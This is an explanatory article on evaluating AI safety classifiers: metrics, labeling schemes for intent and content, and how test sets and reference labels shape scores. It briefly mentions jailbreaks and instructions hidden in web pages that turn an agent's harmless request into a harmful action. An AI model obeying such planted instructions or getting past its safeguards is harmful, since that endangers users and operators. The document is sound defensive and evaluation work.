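# Evaluating safety classifiers for harmful content and auditing their labels

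## What safety classifiers do and how they are scored

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether text or an image breaks a content policy, a written set of rules about what is allowed. Engineers also call it a guard model or a guardrail. Companies that run chatbots use one alongside the chatbot's own model to catch, for example, requests for help with fraud or replies that encourage self-harm. Social media platforms use similar models on their users' posts.

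Anyone who builds or buys a safety classifier wants to know how much harmful material it misses and how much harmless material it blocks. Evaluators usually run the classifier on labeled test items and count how often its decisions match the labels. They treat these reference labels, often called gold labels, as correct, but the people or other models that assign them make mistakes too.

### Where a classifier sits and what it returns

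Some classifiers check the user's request before the chatbot responds. The one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, reads only the request, and the application then allows it, blocks it, logs it or sends it to a human reviewer. Other classifiers read the chatbot's reply, usually with the request as context. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats classifying requests and classifying replies as separate tasks, because users mostly ask for help and assistants mostly provide it. In its example, a user makes a safe request about how to buy a tiger, and the assistant gives an unsafe reply that recommends stealing one from a zoo.

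A third arrangement is to assess the whole conversation. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, label conversations this way because an attacker can build up to a harmful request over several turns, and a reply that looks innocent alone may be harmful in context. The benchmark in *TRACE* (2026) instead scores the prompt, the model's written reasoning and the final response separately.

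A safety classifier's input may include images as well as text. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built at NVIDIA that accepts a user's message with an optional image, the assistant's reply, and a custom policy in ordinary prose.

A safety classifier outputs at least a yes-or-no flag. Most also give a category, such as harassment, self-harm or fraud, from the policy's list of content categories, called a taxonomy. OpenAI's moderation service returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. Llama Guard first writes "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that word serves as its score. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a middle grade of severity, "controversial". Some recent classifiers can also write out their reasons, which helps reviewers but takes longer.

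Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a flag. HaloGuard 1.0 uses a separate threshold for each label, so it flags more readily in high-risk categories. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy and warns against using them to block content automatically. A refusal that discusses harmful content can also trigger a flag.

### From fixed categories to written policies

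The early tools scored comments and posts. Google released Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of text, in 2017. By 2021 Google's Jigsaw unit was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to the trade outlet OODA Loop. The service's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's moderation model, which covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, with separate labels for some severe forms. Inan and colleagues thought such interfaces suited chatbots poorly because they did not distinguish the user from the assistant and each enforced one fixed policy. Their own Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was a language model that took the taxonomy as part of its input,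 so developers could substitute a different one. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) added the detection of refusals and trained its classifier on jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a request to get past a model's safeguards, which earlier open tools handled badly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reasons from a policy that the developer supplies at the time of use, as do the classifiers in *SingGuard* (2026) and *AdaGuard* (2026).

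Fixed-taxonomy classifiers remain in wide use alongside these policy-reading ones. A policy-reading classifier lets an organisation change what it blocks by editing a document, without retraining, but following a long document exactly is hard. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models conversations together with policies of about twenty rules each and asked which rules each conversation broke. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. The figure fell to 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts that no model could have seen in training. This scoring is strict, because a single error fails the whole case.

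OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) used a similar all-or-nothing test. The larger model matched the labels for every supplied policy 46.3% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning from a policy is slow and expensive. It uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that its internal version assesses.

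### The confusion matrix and the basic metrics

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 items, of which 100 are harmful according to the reference labels. The classifier flags 80 of the harmful items and 45 of the harmless ones. A confusion matrix sets out the four possible outcomes:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
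| **Total** | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The common metrics all come from these counts.

- Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful: 100 / 1,000 = 10%.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 80 / 100 = 80%. The remaining 20% is the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags: 45 / 900 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 80 / 125 = 64%.
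- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71.

The false positive rate here is 5%, but 36% of the 125 flagged items are harmless. The first figure is a share of all harmless items, and the second is a share of flagged items. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that match the labels, is 93.5%, but a classifier that never flagged anything would still reach 90%. Markov and colleagues rejected accuracy as a check on their annotators because harmful material was so rare in their traffic (self-harm appeared in 0.04% of sampled prompts) that an annotator could almost always agree with the auditor and still miss most of it.

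F1 avoids that problem by leaving out the true negatives, but when most of the test set is harmful, even a system that flags everything can get a high F1. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Bluesky's own moderation system had already flagged one quarter of the posts, and the annotators judged 83.7% of these harmful. Because Bluesky's system had flagged every post in that quarter, its F1 there was 0.91. Four general-purpose models that had to tell the harmful posts from the harmless ones scored 0.92. On randomly chosen posts, of which 2.7% were harmful, the best of the four scored 0.60 and Bluesky's system scored 0.22. Precision also changes with the share of harmful posts. The model gemma4 had a precision of 0.87 on the flagged posts and 0.42 on the random ones.

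Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate either rise or stay the same. Some developers therefore report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports an area of 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, a difference that a single overall figure would hide.

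### The chain behind a score

Markov and colleagues described a moderation system as depending on a series of steps, from the taxonomy and labelling instructions to quality control. To score a classifier, someone has to write a policy, divide it into a taxonomy, collect test items, give each one a reference label and compare the classifier's output with those labels. A mistake in any of these steps can look like a classifier error or hide a real one.

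An item has no correct label without a policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this with pairs in which the image stays the same but the policy changes, reversing the correct answer. A classifier scores only if it gets both right. Vague policies cause a less obvious problem. Berlin and Swanda note that deployed taxonomies typically define a category in one or two sentences, so every annotator and model fills the gaps from its own prior understanding. Majumdar and colleagues found a similar problem on Bluesky. When they gave models only the names and short descriptions of the categories, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by as much as 25%, which means that much of the models' apparent poor judgment came from missing instructions.

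A classifier's score can be misleading when the test set uses a different taxonomy of harms. Such mismatches are common because, as Singh and colleagues observe, there is no community-wide standard for harm categories. For example, Llama Guard has a category for illegal weapons but Perspective API does not, so on a test set full of weapons requests, Perspective would be marked down for missing content it was never meant to catch.

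The choice of test items can hide errors. In *Bielik Guard* (2026), a comparison of classifiers on Polish user traffic, annotators labelled only texts that at least one classifier had flagged. These labels are enough to compute precision but not recall, because annotators never saw the harmful texts that every classifier missed. There may be many such texts. Majumdar and colleagues searched for posts that resembled flagged ones but that Bluesky's system had let through, and their annotators judged 34.6% of them harmful.

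Some of a classifier's apparent errors may be errors in the benchmark's labels. HaloGuard 1.0's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their classifier disagreed with public benchmarks, and concluded that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of them. The share was 77% among apparent misses and only 3% among apparent false alarms. The exact figures deserve some caution because the developers were judging their own product against their own policy, but *GLiGuard* (2026) also attributes a substantial share of apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. Wrong labels can also raise a classifier's score. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 classifiers on 79,331 items. For about 85% of the items, the reference label was a Perspective API score cut off at 0.5, so a classifier that repeats Perspective's mistakes gets credit for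 them.

The final comparison also depends on how a classifier's middle grade is counted. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" grade as unsafe, which gave it a recall of 84.0% and first place among the 14. Counting the grade as safe would have lowered recall to 46.8% and put it in tenth place, but raised precision from 68.8% to 89.1%. *Baszta* (2026) reports a starker case on a Polish test set, where counting one classifier's middle tier as a flag raised its F1 from 0.263 to 0.623 and its false positive rate from 7.8% to 46.8%.

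Together, these choices can change a model's score substantially. OpenAI's report gives the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model an F1 of 82.9% on the company's own 2022 test set, under its own policies. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, the same model has an F1 of 38.0% and a recall of 24.9%. Both results may be correct, because the policy, the items and the source of the labels all differed. A buyer who saw only one of the two F1 figures would get a very different impression of the model than a buyer who saw only the other.

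### Three questions about an item

Evaluators can judge a test item by whether someone wants to cause or obtain harm, what kind of material it is, and whether what it says is true. Most evaluations score only the first two. The classification prompts in *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on African languages, require a safe or unsafe label and a single category, emphasize the user's main intent, and do not include fact-checking. OpenAI's category for illicit content covers advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts, and its definition does not require that the advice would work.

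A reply that confidently describes a useless method for a crime therefore gets the same content label as one that describes a working method, and a classifier that flags both is correct both times. In the worked example above, the 80% recall is the share of forbidden material that the classifier caught. The confusion matrix does not show how many of the 80 items it caught contained accurate information.

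Misinformation is the awkward category because its name implies falsehood. Rao and colleagues include it in WildGuard's taxonomy, and Harsh and colleagues have a category for health misinformation. But the annotators of WildGuard's test set judged whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. They did not separately label whether claims were true.

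## Separating intent, content category and truth in the labels

A single "harmful" label often mixes several judgments. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), a paper on training chatbots to refuse, includes a guideline that counts a reply as unsafe only if it responds to a harmful request and offers specific information that someone could use to carry out the harm. A reply that gives only partial information, not enough to complete the task, does not count as unsafe. An annotator who follows this guideline has to judge both what the reply is about and whether its information would be enough. The second judgment can require knowledge of chemistry or banking that the annotator lacks, and the finished label does not record how the annotator made that judgment.

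Separate labels for intent, content and truth make these judgments visible.

### Two labels for each conversation

Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, give each conversation two yes-or-no labels for each harm category. The intent label is positive if there is an attempt to cause or obtain harm. The content label is positive if harmful material appears anywhere in the conversation.

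Two of their examples concern harassment. In one, a user asks a chatbot to draft a defamatory message about a coworker. The intent is clear whether or not the chatbot complies. In the other, a user with no hostile aim asks for a summary of a public forum thread. If people in the thread are coordinating abuse against a real person, the summary may repeat it. A scheme with one label per category would mark both conversations as harassment, and an operator could not tell from the label whether the user meant harm.

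The two labels combine in four ways:

| Intent | Content | What an operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Someone sought harmful help and the system did not supply it. |
| No | Yes | Harmful material entered a conversation with a benign request, through the model's reply, a retrieved document or a tool's output. |
| Yes | Yes | A safeguard failed, if the system produced or surfaced the material. If the user supplied it, there may have been no failure. |
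| No | No | The conversation is clean. It may still discuss the topic safely. |

Different operators will act on different rows. A consumer chatbot company may ignore intent, since asking is not itself a violation, and block only harmful content. A business may want to log every request labeled as having harmful intent so its security team can investigate repeat abusers, even when the model refused. The second row matters most for AI agents that read documents and use tools, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page and turn an innocent request into a harmful action.

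For the third row, an operator who counts safeguard failures also has to record who introduced the harmful material. Suppose a user pastes in a threatening letter and asks the assistant to make it more frightening, and the assistant refuses. Under Berlin and Swanda's rules, intent is positive. Content may be positive too, because the threat appears in the conversation. The labels would then match those of a conversation in which the assistant wrote the threat itself.

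The written definitions behind these labels are long, and the one for harassment has more than 300 lines. It requires a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour, so even the content label can depend on a state of mind, though it may be that of the people in the forum thread rather than the user. Many of the rules cover narrow cases. For example, a threat quoted in news reporting or moderation work does not count as harmful content. Successive additions of such rules raised the harassment definition's F1 on the safety benchmark HarmBench from 0.47 to 0.65, but the later version still missed 48% of the harassment there.

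### Wording, intent and practical guidance

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) label a text safe or unsafe independently under each of three criteria.

- Appearance concerns the surface of the text. A text is unsafe if sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant. One mild swear word is safe.
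- Intention concerns the author. A text is unsafe if the author expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour. Quoting or reporting such behaviour is safe.
- Demonstration concerns practical guidance. A text is unsafe if it contains methods, steps or details that a reader could imitate. A request for such guidance is safe, because the request does not contain any.

Their intention criterion resembles Cisco's intent label, but it also covers people who merely wish for harm or approve of it. The other two criteria divide what Cisco calls content. This is useful because annotators need different evidence to recognise a slur than to recognise instructions for fraud, though both are harmful.

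The study asked whether language models that do well on ordinary moderation benchmarks can apply one criterion at a time. Existing benchmarks had no separate labels for the three criteria, so the researchers derived them. They had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 10 on six features: sensitive wording (*f*₁), harm-related themes (*f*₂), the author's support for what the text describes (*f*₃), procedural steps (*f*₄), vivid detail (*f*₅), and neutrality or critical distance (*f*₆). Fixed rules then turned the scores into labels:

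- Appearance is unsafe if *f*₁ > 2.
- Intention is unsafe if *f*₂ > 3, *f*₃ > 3 and *f*₃ − *f*₆ > 2.
- Demonstration is unsafe if *f*₂ > 3 and either *f*₄ > 4 or *f*₅ > 4.

The subtraction in the second rule protects journalists and critics. A news report about an attack has a harmful theme, but its neutrality score is high and its support score is low, so it passes. None of the six features measures accuracy, and the researchers told GPT-4.1 to rate the text without using external knowledge.

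To check the derived labels, five people with a background in language research labelled 200 of the texts. Their majority label matched the derived label for 82% of texts on appearance, 84% on intention and 98% on demonstration. Individual annotators agreed with one another less often, at 70%, 71% and 83% respectively.

Four models then classified texts from four public datasets: online comments, posts from X, OpenAI's moderation test set, and ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of at least 0.92 on every dataset when scored against the original, mixed labels, but recall fell sharply under some of the separate criteria. Gemini found 25% of the online comments with unsafe intention, and GPT-5.2 found 33%. Both still had an accuracy above 90% on that criterion because few of the comments had unsafe intention. Each found 20% of the posts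 from X that gave practical guidance. On the two datasets where the researchers examined error types, most of the models' errors under the appearance criterion were false positives, in which they flagged mild or joking language.

A further test used only texts for which two criteria give different labels, and a model had to get both right. A model that ignored the criterion and gave the same answer both times would score zero, and random guessing would average 0.25. When the two criteria were intention and demonstration, the four models scored between 0.06 and 0.17 on ToxicChat. The best score on any dataset was 0.53. For example, one text asked how to kill someone and escape punishment. Llama 3.1 classified it as unsafe under both criteria, although it contained no method.

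These results call for some caution because the reference labels come from another model's scores and from thresholds that the researchers chose, although they found the same broad pattern with looser and stricter thresholds. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human annotators had long guidelines with worked examples while the models had a short paragraph for each criterion. Fuller instructions might have helped the models, but the short paragraph on demonstration already stated that a mere request is safe, so Llama's mistake was not due to a missing rule. Buyers of a classifier with separate intent and content outputs should test whether the two outputs differ when they ought to.

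### Intent labels as training data

Two other projects in 2026 used intent labels to train classifiers. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from the Chinese company Ant Group that produces three labels in a fixed order: an intent (Normal, Risky or Attack), one of nine risk categories, and a safety grade (Safe, Unsafe or Borderline). The classifier is a language model that writes its output piece by piece, so each label can influence the ones after it.

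However, DT-Guard's intent label mixes intent with content. "Normal" covers benign intent and any safe reply, "Risky" means unsafe content without attack techniques, and "Attack" means an unsafe prompt that uses a jailbreak. An annotator has to judge whether the content is unsafe to choose between Normal and Risky, and has to look at the technique to choose Attack. The proportions in the training data fit this reading, since 58.1% of the 811,897 samples are Normal and 55.4% are Safe.

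The Borderline grade also depends partly on how consistently the language model GLM-5.1 labeled a sample. Liu and colleagues used GLM-5.1 to relabel samples from existing datasets. If its safety label differed from the original, they ran the model three more times. Experts reviewed the samples with unanimous results, and those with split results were graded Borderline.

Adding the intent labels to DT-Guard's training raised average F1 from 0.851 to 0.856. F1 rose from 0.855 to 0.863 for classifying requests, but only from 0.847 to 0.848 for replies. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training runs. Most of DT-Guard's later improvement came from extra training on difficult cases.

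Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, found larger effects with a different kind of intent label. Their annotators wrote one sentence describing what the user wanted, then separately judged how harmful the prompt was. The researchers instructed them to describe the underlying goal and leave out any jailbreak technique, which is what DT-Guard's Attack label records. From WildGuard's training data, the researchers selected prompts that were hard to classify, meaning that three classifiers gave them an average probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. After quality checks, 1,275 prompts remained.

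They fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on these prompts. The version trained to give only the harm label had an F1 of 0.668 on two validation sets, compared with 0.750 for the version trained to write the intent before the label.

The strongest classifier came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and receives a reward for good ones. Rewarding the correct label and format gave an average F1 of 0.818 on five benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.807 to 0.830). Adding a reward for an intent sentence that matched the human one raised this to 0.836 (0.824 to 0.847), though the intervals overlap slightly. Both versions had to write out an intent, so this comparison measures the value of getting the intent right, but not the value of writing one at all.

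In another experiment, Ferrao and colleagues kept the prompts and training method the same and changed only the labels. F1 was 0.800 with WildGuard's original labels, 0.811 with the new human harm labels, and 0.822 with the human intent sentences added as well. About half of the gain therefore came from better harm labels.

A model can describe a user's intent correctly and still give the wrong harm label. In a few cases, the fine-tuned model and the model trained with reinforcement learning described the user's goal in nearly the same words but gave opposite labels. The fine-tuned model had correctly described a harmless request but labeled it harmful because of an alarming keyword.

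### Six exchanges under three schemes

The following exchanges are invented, and the labels come from applying each scheme's written definitions. For the second scheme, the table labels each exchange as one text. DT-Guard classifies the request and the reply separately, so its column gives an intent and a safety grade for each. The table leaves the risk category blank because it would only name the subject.

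| Exchange | Berlin and Swanda: intent, content | Zhang and colleagues: appearance, intention, demonstration | Liu and colleagues: request; reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a neutral news report about a trial, which briefly quotes a threat, and asks for a headline. | No, no | Safe, safe, safe | Normal, Safe; Normal, Safe |
| A user writes of wanting to hurt a neighbour but mentions no method and asks for nothing. The assistant urges calm. | Disputable, no | Safe, unsafe, safe | Risky, Unsafe; Normal, Safe |
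| A shop owner asks for a summary of online comments. The summary repeats a campaign of vicious abuse against a named cashier. | No, yes | Unsafe, safe, safe | Normal, Safe; Risky, Unsafe |
| A user asks how to cheat an insurer. The assistant confidently gives steps that would not work. | Yes, yes | Safe, unsafe, unsafe | Risky, Unsafe; Risky, Unsafe |
| A user asks for a message to frighten a former partner. The assistant refuses. | Yes, no | Safe, unsafe, safe | Risky, Unsafe; Normal, Safe |
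| A user asks how to preserve beans at home. The assistant gives wrong advice that could make a family ill. | No, no | Safe, safe, safe | Normal, Safe; Normal, Safe |

The schemes differ on how to label a user's statement that they want to hurt a neighbour. Zhang and colleagues give a very similar sentence as an example of unsafe intention, because the author wants real harm. Cisco's definition requires an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and this user has asked for nothing. The label depends on whether the policy treats the statement as a threat.

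In both the news report and the shop owner's summary, someone repeats another person's hostile words. Only the first gets a negative content label, because of the ruling on threats quoted in reporting. Without that ruling, two careful annotators could easily disagree about either exchange.

The insurance example would have the same labels if the assistant's steps worked. The advice about beans has the opposite problem, because it could seriously hurt someone but every label is negative or safe. A policy with a category for health misinformation might catch it if the annotator knew the advice was wrong.

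### Wording the instructions

An annotator who has just decided that a user is malicious tends to see harmful material in the reply too. Zhang and colleagues therefore told their annotators never to infer one unsafe label from another. They also allowed "uncertain" as an answer for ambiguous texts and asked for a brief explanation.

The definition of content should describe what an annotator can see on the page, such as ordered steps or a named target. Words like "effective", "usable" or "sufficient" add a judgment about whether the material works, and "malicious" adds one about intent. These judgments are hard to remove completely. In the six-feature scoring above, purely theoretical guidance with no practical use gets a low score for procedural steps, so scoring still requires some judgment of what is practical.

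For each category, an instruction sheet could ask:

1. Is anyone trying to cause or obtain this kind of harm? If so, who, and which words show it?
2. Does material that the policy forbids appear? If so, did it come from the user, the assistant, a document or a tool?
3. Has anyone checked whether the factual claims are true? If not, write "not assessed".

The third field is worth including even if its value is the same for every example, because a later user of the dataset could otherwise assume that a positive content label means the instructions work.

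### Reading intent from text

Annotators have to infer intent, which is a state of mind, from text alone. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2024), in *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content*, point out that platform policies often refer to intent although it is not a feature of content. Courts face the same difficulty and look for outward evidence that someone wanted a result (purpose) or knew it was likely (knowledge). On social media, it may also be unclear whose intent matters, since one person can share another's post for a different reason. Short texts give little evidence of intent. Wang and colleagues describe a toxicity classifier that flagged a joking threat to kill someone over unwashed dishes.

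Annotators can reduce the guesswork by inferring intent only from the prompt and assuming nothing else about the user's motives, as Ferrao and colleagues instructed theirs to do. Even so, pairs of annotators judging the same prompt agreed only moderately on whether it was harmful, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.55. The annotators also gave 27.5% of the prompts a different harm label from the one in the original dataset. These prompts were chosen for their difficulty, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary traffic.

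Detailed rules do not settle every label. Berlin and Swanda looked at a sample of cases in which leading models still disagreed after reading the same full definition. Most were ambiguous, and a human could decide them only by relying on a prior view of how suspicious to be of the user. In one case, a user asked about building a botnet, a network of remotely controlled computers, on their own equipment "for learning", but wanted it to be as hard to detect as possible. One model accepted the stated purpose, while the other five labelled the request as attempted cybercrime.

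A security student and a criminal could send that request in identical words. Suppose 100 people send it and five of them plan a crime. A label based on the text alone has to be the same for all 100. A positive label for criminal intent is wrong about 95 people, and a negative label is wrong about five. Reading the request more carefully cannot separate the two groups, but other evidence might, such as the user's verified job or earlier conversations. An operator who chooses the positive label accepts 95 false suspicions in order to catch five criminals.

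For a legitimate user who is wrongly flagged, a blocked answer is an inconvenience, but a positive intent label in a company's security log can start an investigation of a named employee. The mistake is also hard to find in an evaluation. If annotators label a student's legitimate request as harmful and the classifier flags it, the false accusation counts as a true positive and raises the classifier's measured recall.

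Some groups are more likely to sound suspicious than others. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined how moderation models treat slurs that members of a targeted group use positively about themselves. Some of the models' written explanations cited a lack of positive intent, which in effect puts the burden on the speaker to prove innocence. The researchers also added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's safety classifier, saying that this reclaimed language is not a violation. Its scores moved only slightly relative to the 0.5 threshold for flagging.

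Instagram has asked people who share hate speech in order to challenge it to make their intent clear. This helps users who know the rule, but others with an innocent purpose may see no reason to explain it. Attackers also have good reason to invent an innocent purpose, and the prompts that Ferrao and colleagues collected include many such cover stories. Letting a stated purpose always settle the label would lead attackers to state one, but never letting it do so would make honest explanations useless.

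Some developers therefore avoid intent labels. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small policy-reading classifier on written policies that deliberately leave out authors' intentions and the truth of claims. Their training method needs policies that different people apply in nearly the same way, with an F1 of at least 0.9 between readers. That agreement is difficult to reach when applying a policy requires outside information or subjective interpretation.

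### The case for leaving truth out

The consistency argument from Chakrabarti and colleagues counts equally against labelling intent and labelling truth, so evaluators who keep the intent label and drop the truth label need other reasons for doing so. Four common-sense reasons are available, but each has a weakness.

Most annotators cannot verify specialist claims. The six annotators in the study by Ferrao and colleagues were university students with some training in language processing. There is no reason to expect such a group to know whether a chemical procedure works or a legal loophole exists, and labels based on their guesses would add noise. That is a good reason not to ask them, but an evaluator could still send a small sample to specialists to estimate the share of accurate claims. Anyone can check many other claims, such as whether a crisis line's phone number is correct. Skipping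 these checks saves effort, but there is evidence that leaving facts unchecked can distort an evaluation's results.

Checking whether dangerous instructions work is itself hazardous. Testing a weapon design could injure the tester, and a file that marks which instructions work would be more useful to a criminal than the unsorted originals. Even the labelling rules can be sensitive. Berlin and Swanda do not publish their full definitions, partly because someone could misuse the detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour. But the hazard is concentrated in a few categories. Checking a false vaccine claim against medical references, for example, endangers nobody. In the dangerous categories, an expert can often judge a method without trying it, and an evaluator can publish the overall share of working answers without identifying them.

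Someone who asks for help poisoning a relative is dangerous even if the assistant's answer is nonsense, and an operator may want to act before that person finds a better source. This justifies leaving truth out of the intent label, but not necessarily out of the content label. Recall counts a missed method the same whether or not it works, so an evaluator who wants to compare how much danger two classifiers let through also needs some measure of whether the material works.

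Wrong instructions can still injure people. Someone who follows a faulty recipe for an explosive may lose a hand, so a classifier should not let the recipe through merely because it would fail at its purpose, and annotators should not excuse harmful material for being inaccurate. The risk of injury is also a reason to check accuracy, because some wrong instructions are dangerous and others do nothing, and only someone who understands them can tell which. False advice can also injure people who never asked for anything harmful. In the example of the preserved beans, the user had no bad intent and the reply contained no forbidden material, so the only problem was that the advice was false.

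## Choosing test items and giving them reference labels

After defining the labels, an evaluator chooses the test items and the people or models that will label them. Both choices affect the score. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety classifier for finance, medicine and law, along with a test set of 2,275 items, and describes both choices in detail.

### Real traffic or written items

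Real conversations contain the slang and half-finished sentences of actual users, and a random sample of them reflects how often users make harmful requests. Such requests are usually so rare that the sample may include only a handful. Evaluators can get more by using an existing classifier to pick the items. Choi and colleagues did this for part of their training data, using the labels of OpenAI's moderation tool to draw a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations. A test set built this way would contain few of the harmful prompts that OpenAI's tool misses, which is much the same gap as in the Polish comparison described earlier.

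Writing new test items solves the shortage. For the specialist part of their data, Choi and colleagues extracted technical terms from Wikipedia and cut the list to 2,646 that could plausibly appear in a harmful request. GPT-4o then wrote harmful prompts about the terms, and harmless ones based on Wikipedia articles. An older model, Mistral 7B, wrote most of the replies because it refuses less often than newer models.

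A classifier may learn the style of the model that generated its training replies. When Choi and colleagues used a newer, larger Mistral model instead of an older one to generate the training replies, their classifier's average F1 for replies fell from 0.785 to 0.743 on public benchmarks but rose from 0.927 to 0.945 on their own test. They think the older model's style is closer to that of the public benchmarks, many of which contain replies from older or smaller models.

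Their training and test items also came from the same process. On the test prompts, their classifier had an F1 of 0.933, and WildGuard, the best of the others, had 0.844. When trained without the specialist items, it scored 0.853, so nearly all of its lead depended on them. It may have learned about finance and medicine from these items, or how GPT-4o phrases a harmful prompt. A test on specialist prompts from another source would help show which.

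### The share of harmful items

Test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful material than real traffic does. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) assembles a collection called GuardZoo from nine older datasets. Half of its 32,460 items are harmful, compared with 2.7% of the randomly chosen Bluesky posts described earlier. F1 depends on this share. The classifier in the earlier worked example had an F1 of 0.71 when a tenth of the items were harmful. With the same recall and false positive rate, it would score 0.86 if half were harmful and 0.24 if one in a hundred were.

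This effect can look like a failure to generalise. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned several classifiers on seven of the nine datasets and tested them on the other two, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation test set. For four of the classifiers, F1 fell from about 0.91 on new items from the familiar datasets to between 0.37 and 0.66 on the unfamiliar ones, but accuracy fell only from 88–89% to 81–85%.

Together, the two metrics imply that nearly 60% of the familiar items were harmful, but at most about a quarter of the unfamiliar ones. With that smaller share of harmful items, a classifier's F1 would drop to roughly 0.6 to 0.7 even if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. The fine-tuned versions of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma scored 0.66, so their recall and false positive rates may have worsened little or not at all. Two sizes of Qwen3Guard scored 0.46 and 0.37, which the smaller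 share of harmful items cannot explain on its own.

### Matched pairs

If a test's harmful items mention weapons and its harmless items mention holidays, a classifier can score well just by detecting mentions of weapons. A matched pair removes that shortcut by keeping the topic and vocabulary and changing only the intent. For example, one prompt might ask for help forging a prescription, while the other asks how a pharmacist can recognise a forged one. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses such pairs as training data, but they are just as useful in a test.

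*Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026), a paper on classifiers for clinical use, describes a test collection of 4,875 pairs. One part contains 1,800 harmful medical requests, each with a harmless counterpart about the same condition. The same process generated both kinds of request so that style would not reveal which requests were harmful, and their average lengths are almost identical, at 123.5 and 123.8 characters.

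Matched pairs tend to lower a classifier's score because they leave out the easy cases. They also tend to give a higher false positive rate than users would experience, since most harmless messages in real traffic have nothing to do with forbidden topics. XSTest, an older test with a similar purpose, contains 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a student's question about how not to "bomb" a test. The classifier in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless prompts (ten of them), but this is not an estimate of the share of ordinary messages it would block.

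Pairs can also create new shortcuts. HaloGuard's harmless halves each name four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies or similar references, and are written from the viewpoint of a defender or scholar. If the harmful halves name fewer, a classifier could learn to treat such references as a sign of safety. Pairs leave out the hardest cases of intent, in which a student and a criminal send identical words, because the two halves must differ in wording.

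### Specialist subjects and languages

In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts may want help with deception, but an annotator or classifier that misreads the term could easily label the request safe. Choi and colleagues designed their test to catch misses of this kind.

Specialist test items affect classifiers' scores differently. WildGuard's F1 on prompts was nearly the same on the public benchmarks (0.842) as on the ExpGuard test (0.844), while the stricter version of Aegis-Guard rose from 0.755 to 0.829. ShieldGemma fell from 0.684 to 0.173, and OpenAI's moderation tool fell from 0.367 to 0.005. Choi and colleagues treat such results as evidence that general tools cannot handle specialist content, but part of the gap is probably due to differences in which harms the classifiers' categories cover.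 About 97% of the harmful finance items in their full dataset concern fraud or criminal planning, and the OpenAI model that Markov and colleagues described had no category for either.

ExpGuard's data is entirely in English, and a classifier's score in one language is a poor guide to its score in another. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) uses 779 prompts that people wrote directly in French, Arabic, Korean or Japanese. About half require local knowledge, such as regional slang. A translated English test would contain little of this local material. When 13 models classified the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first in Korean and seventh in Japanese.

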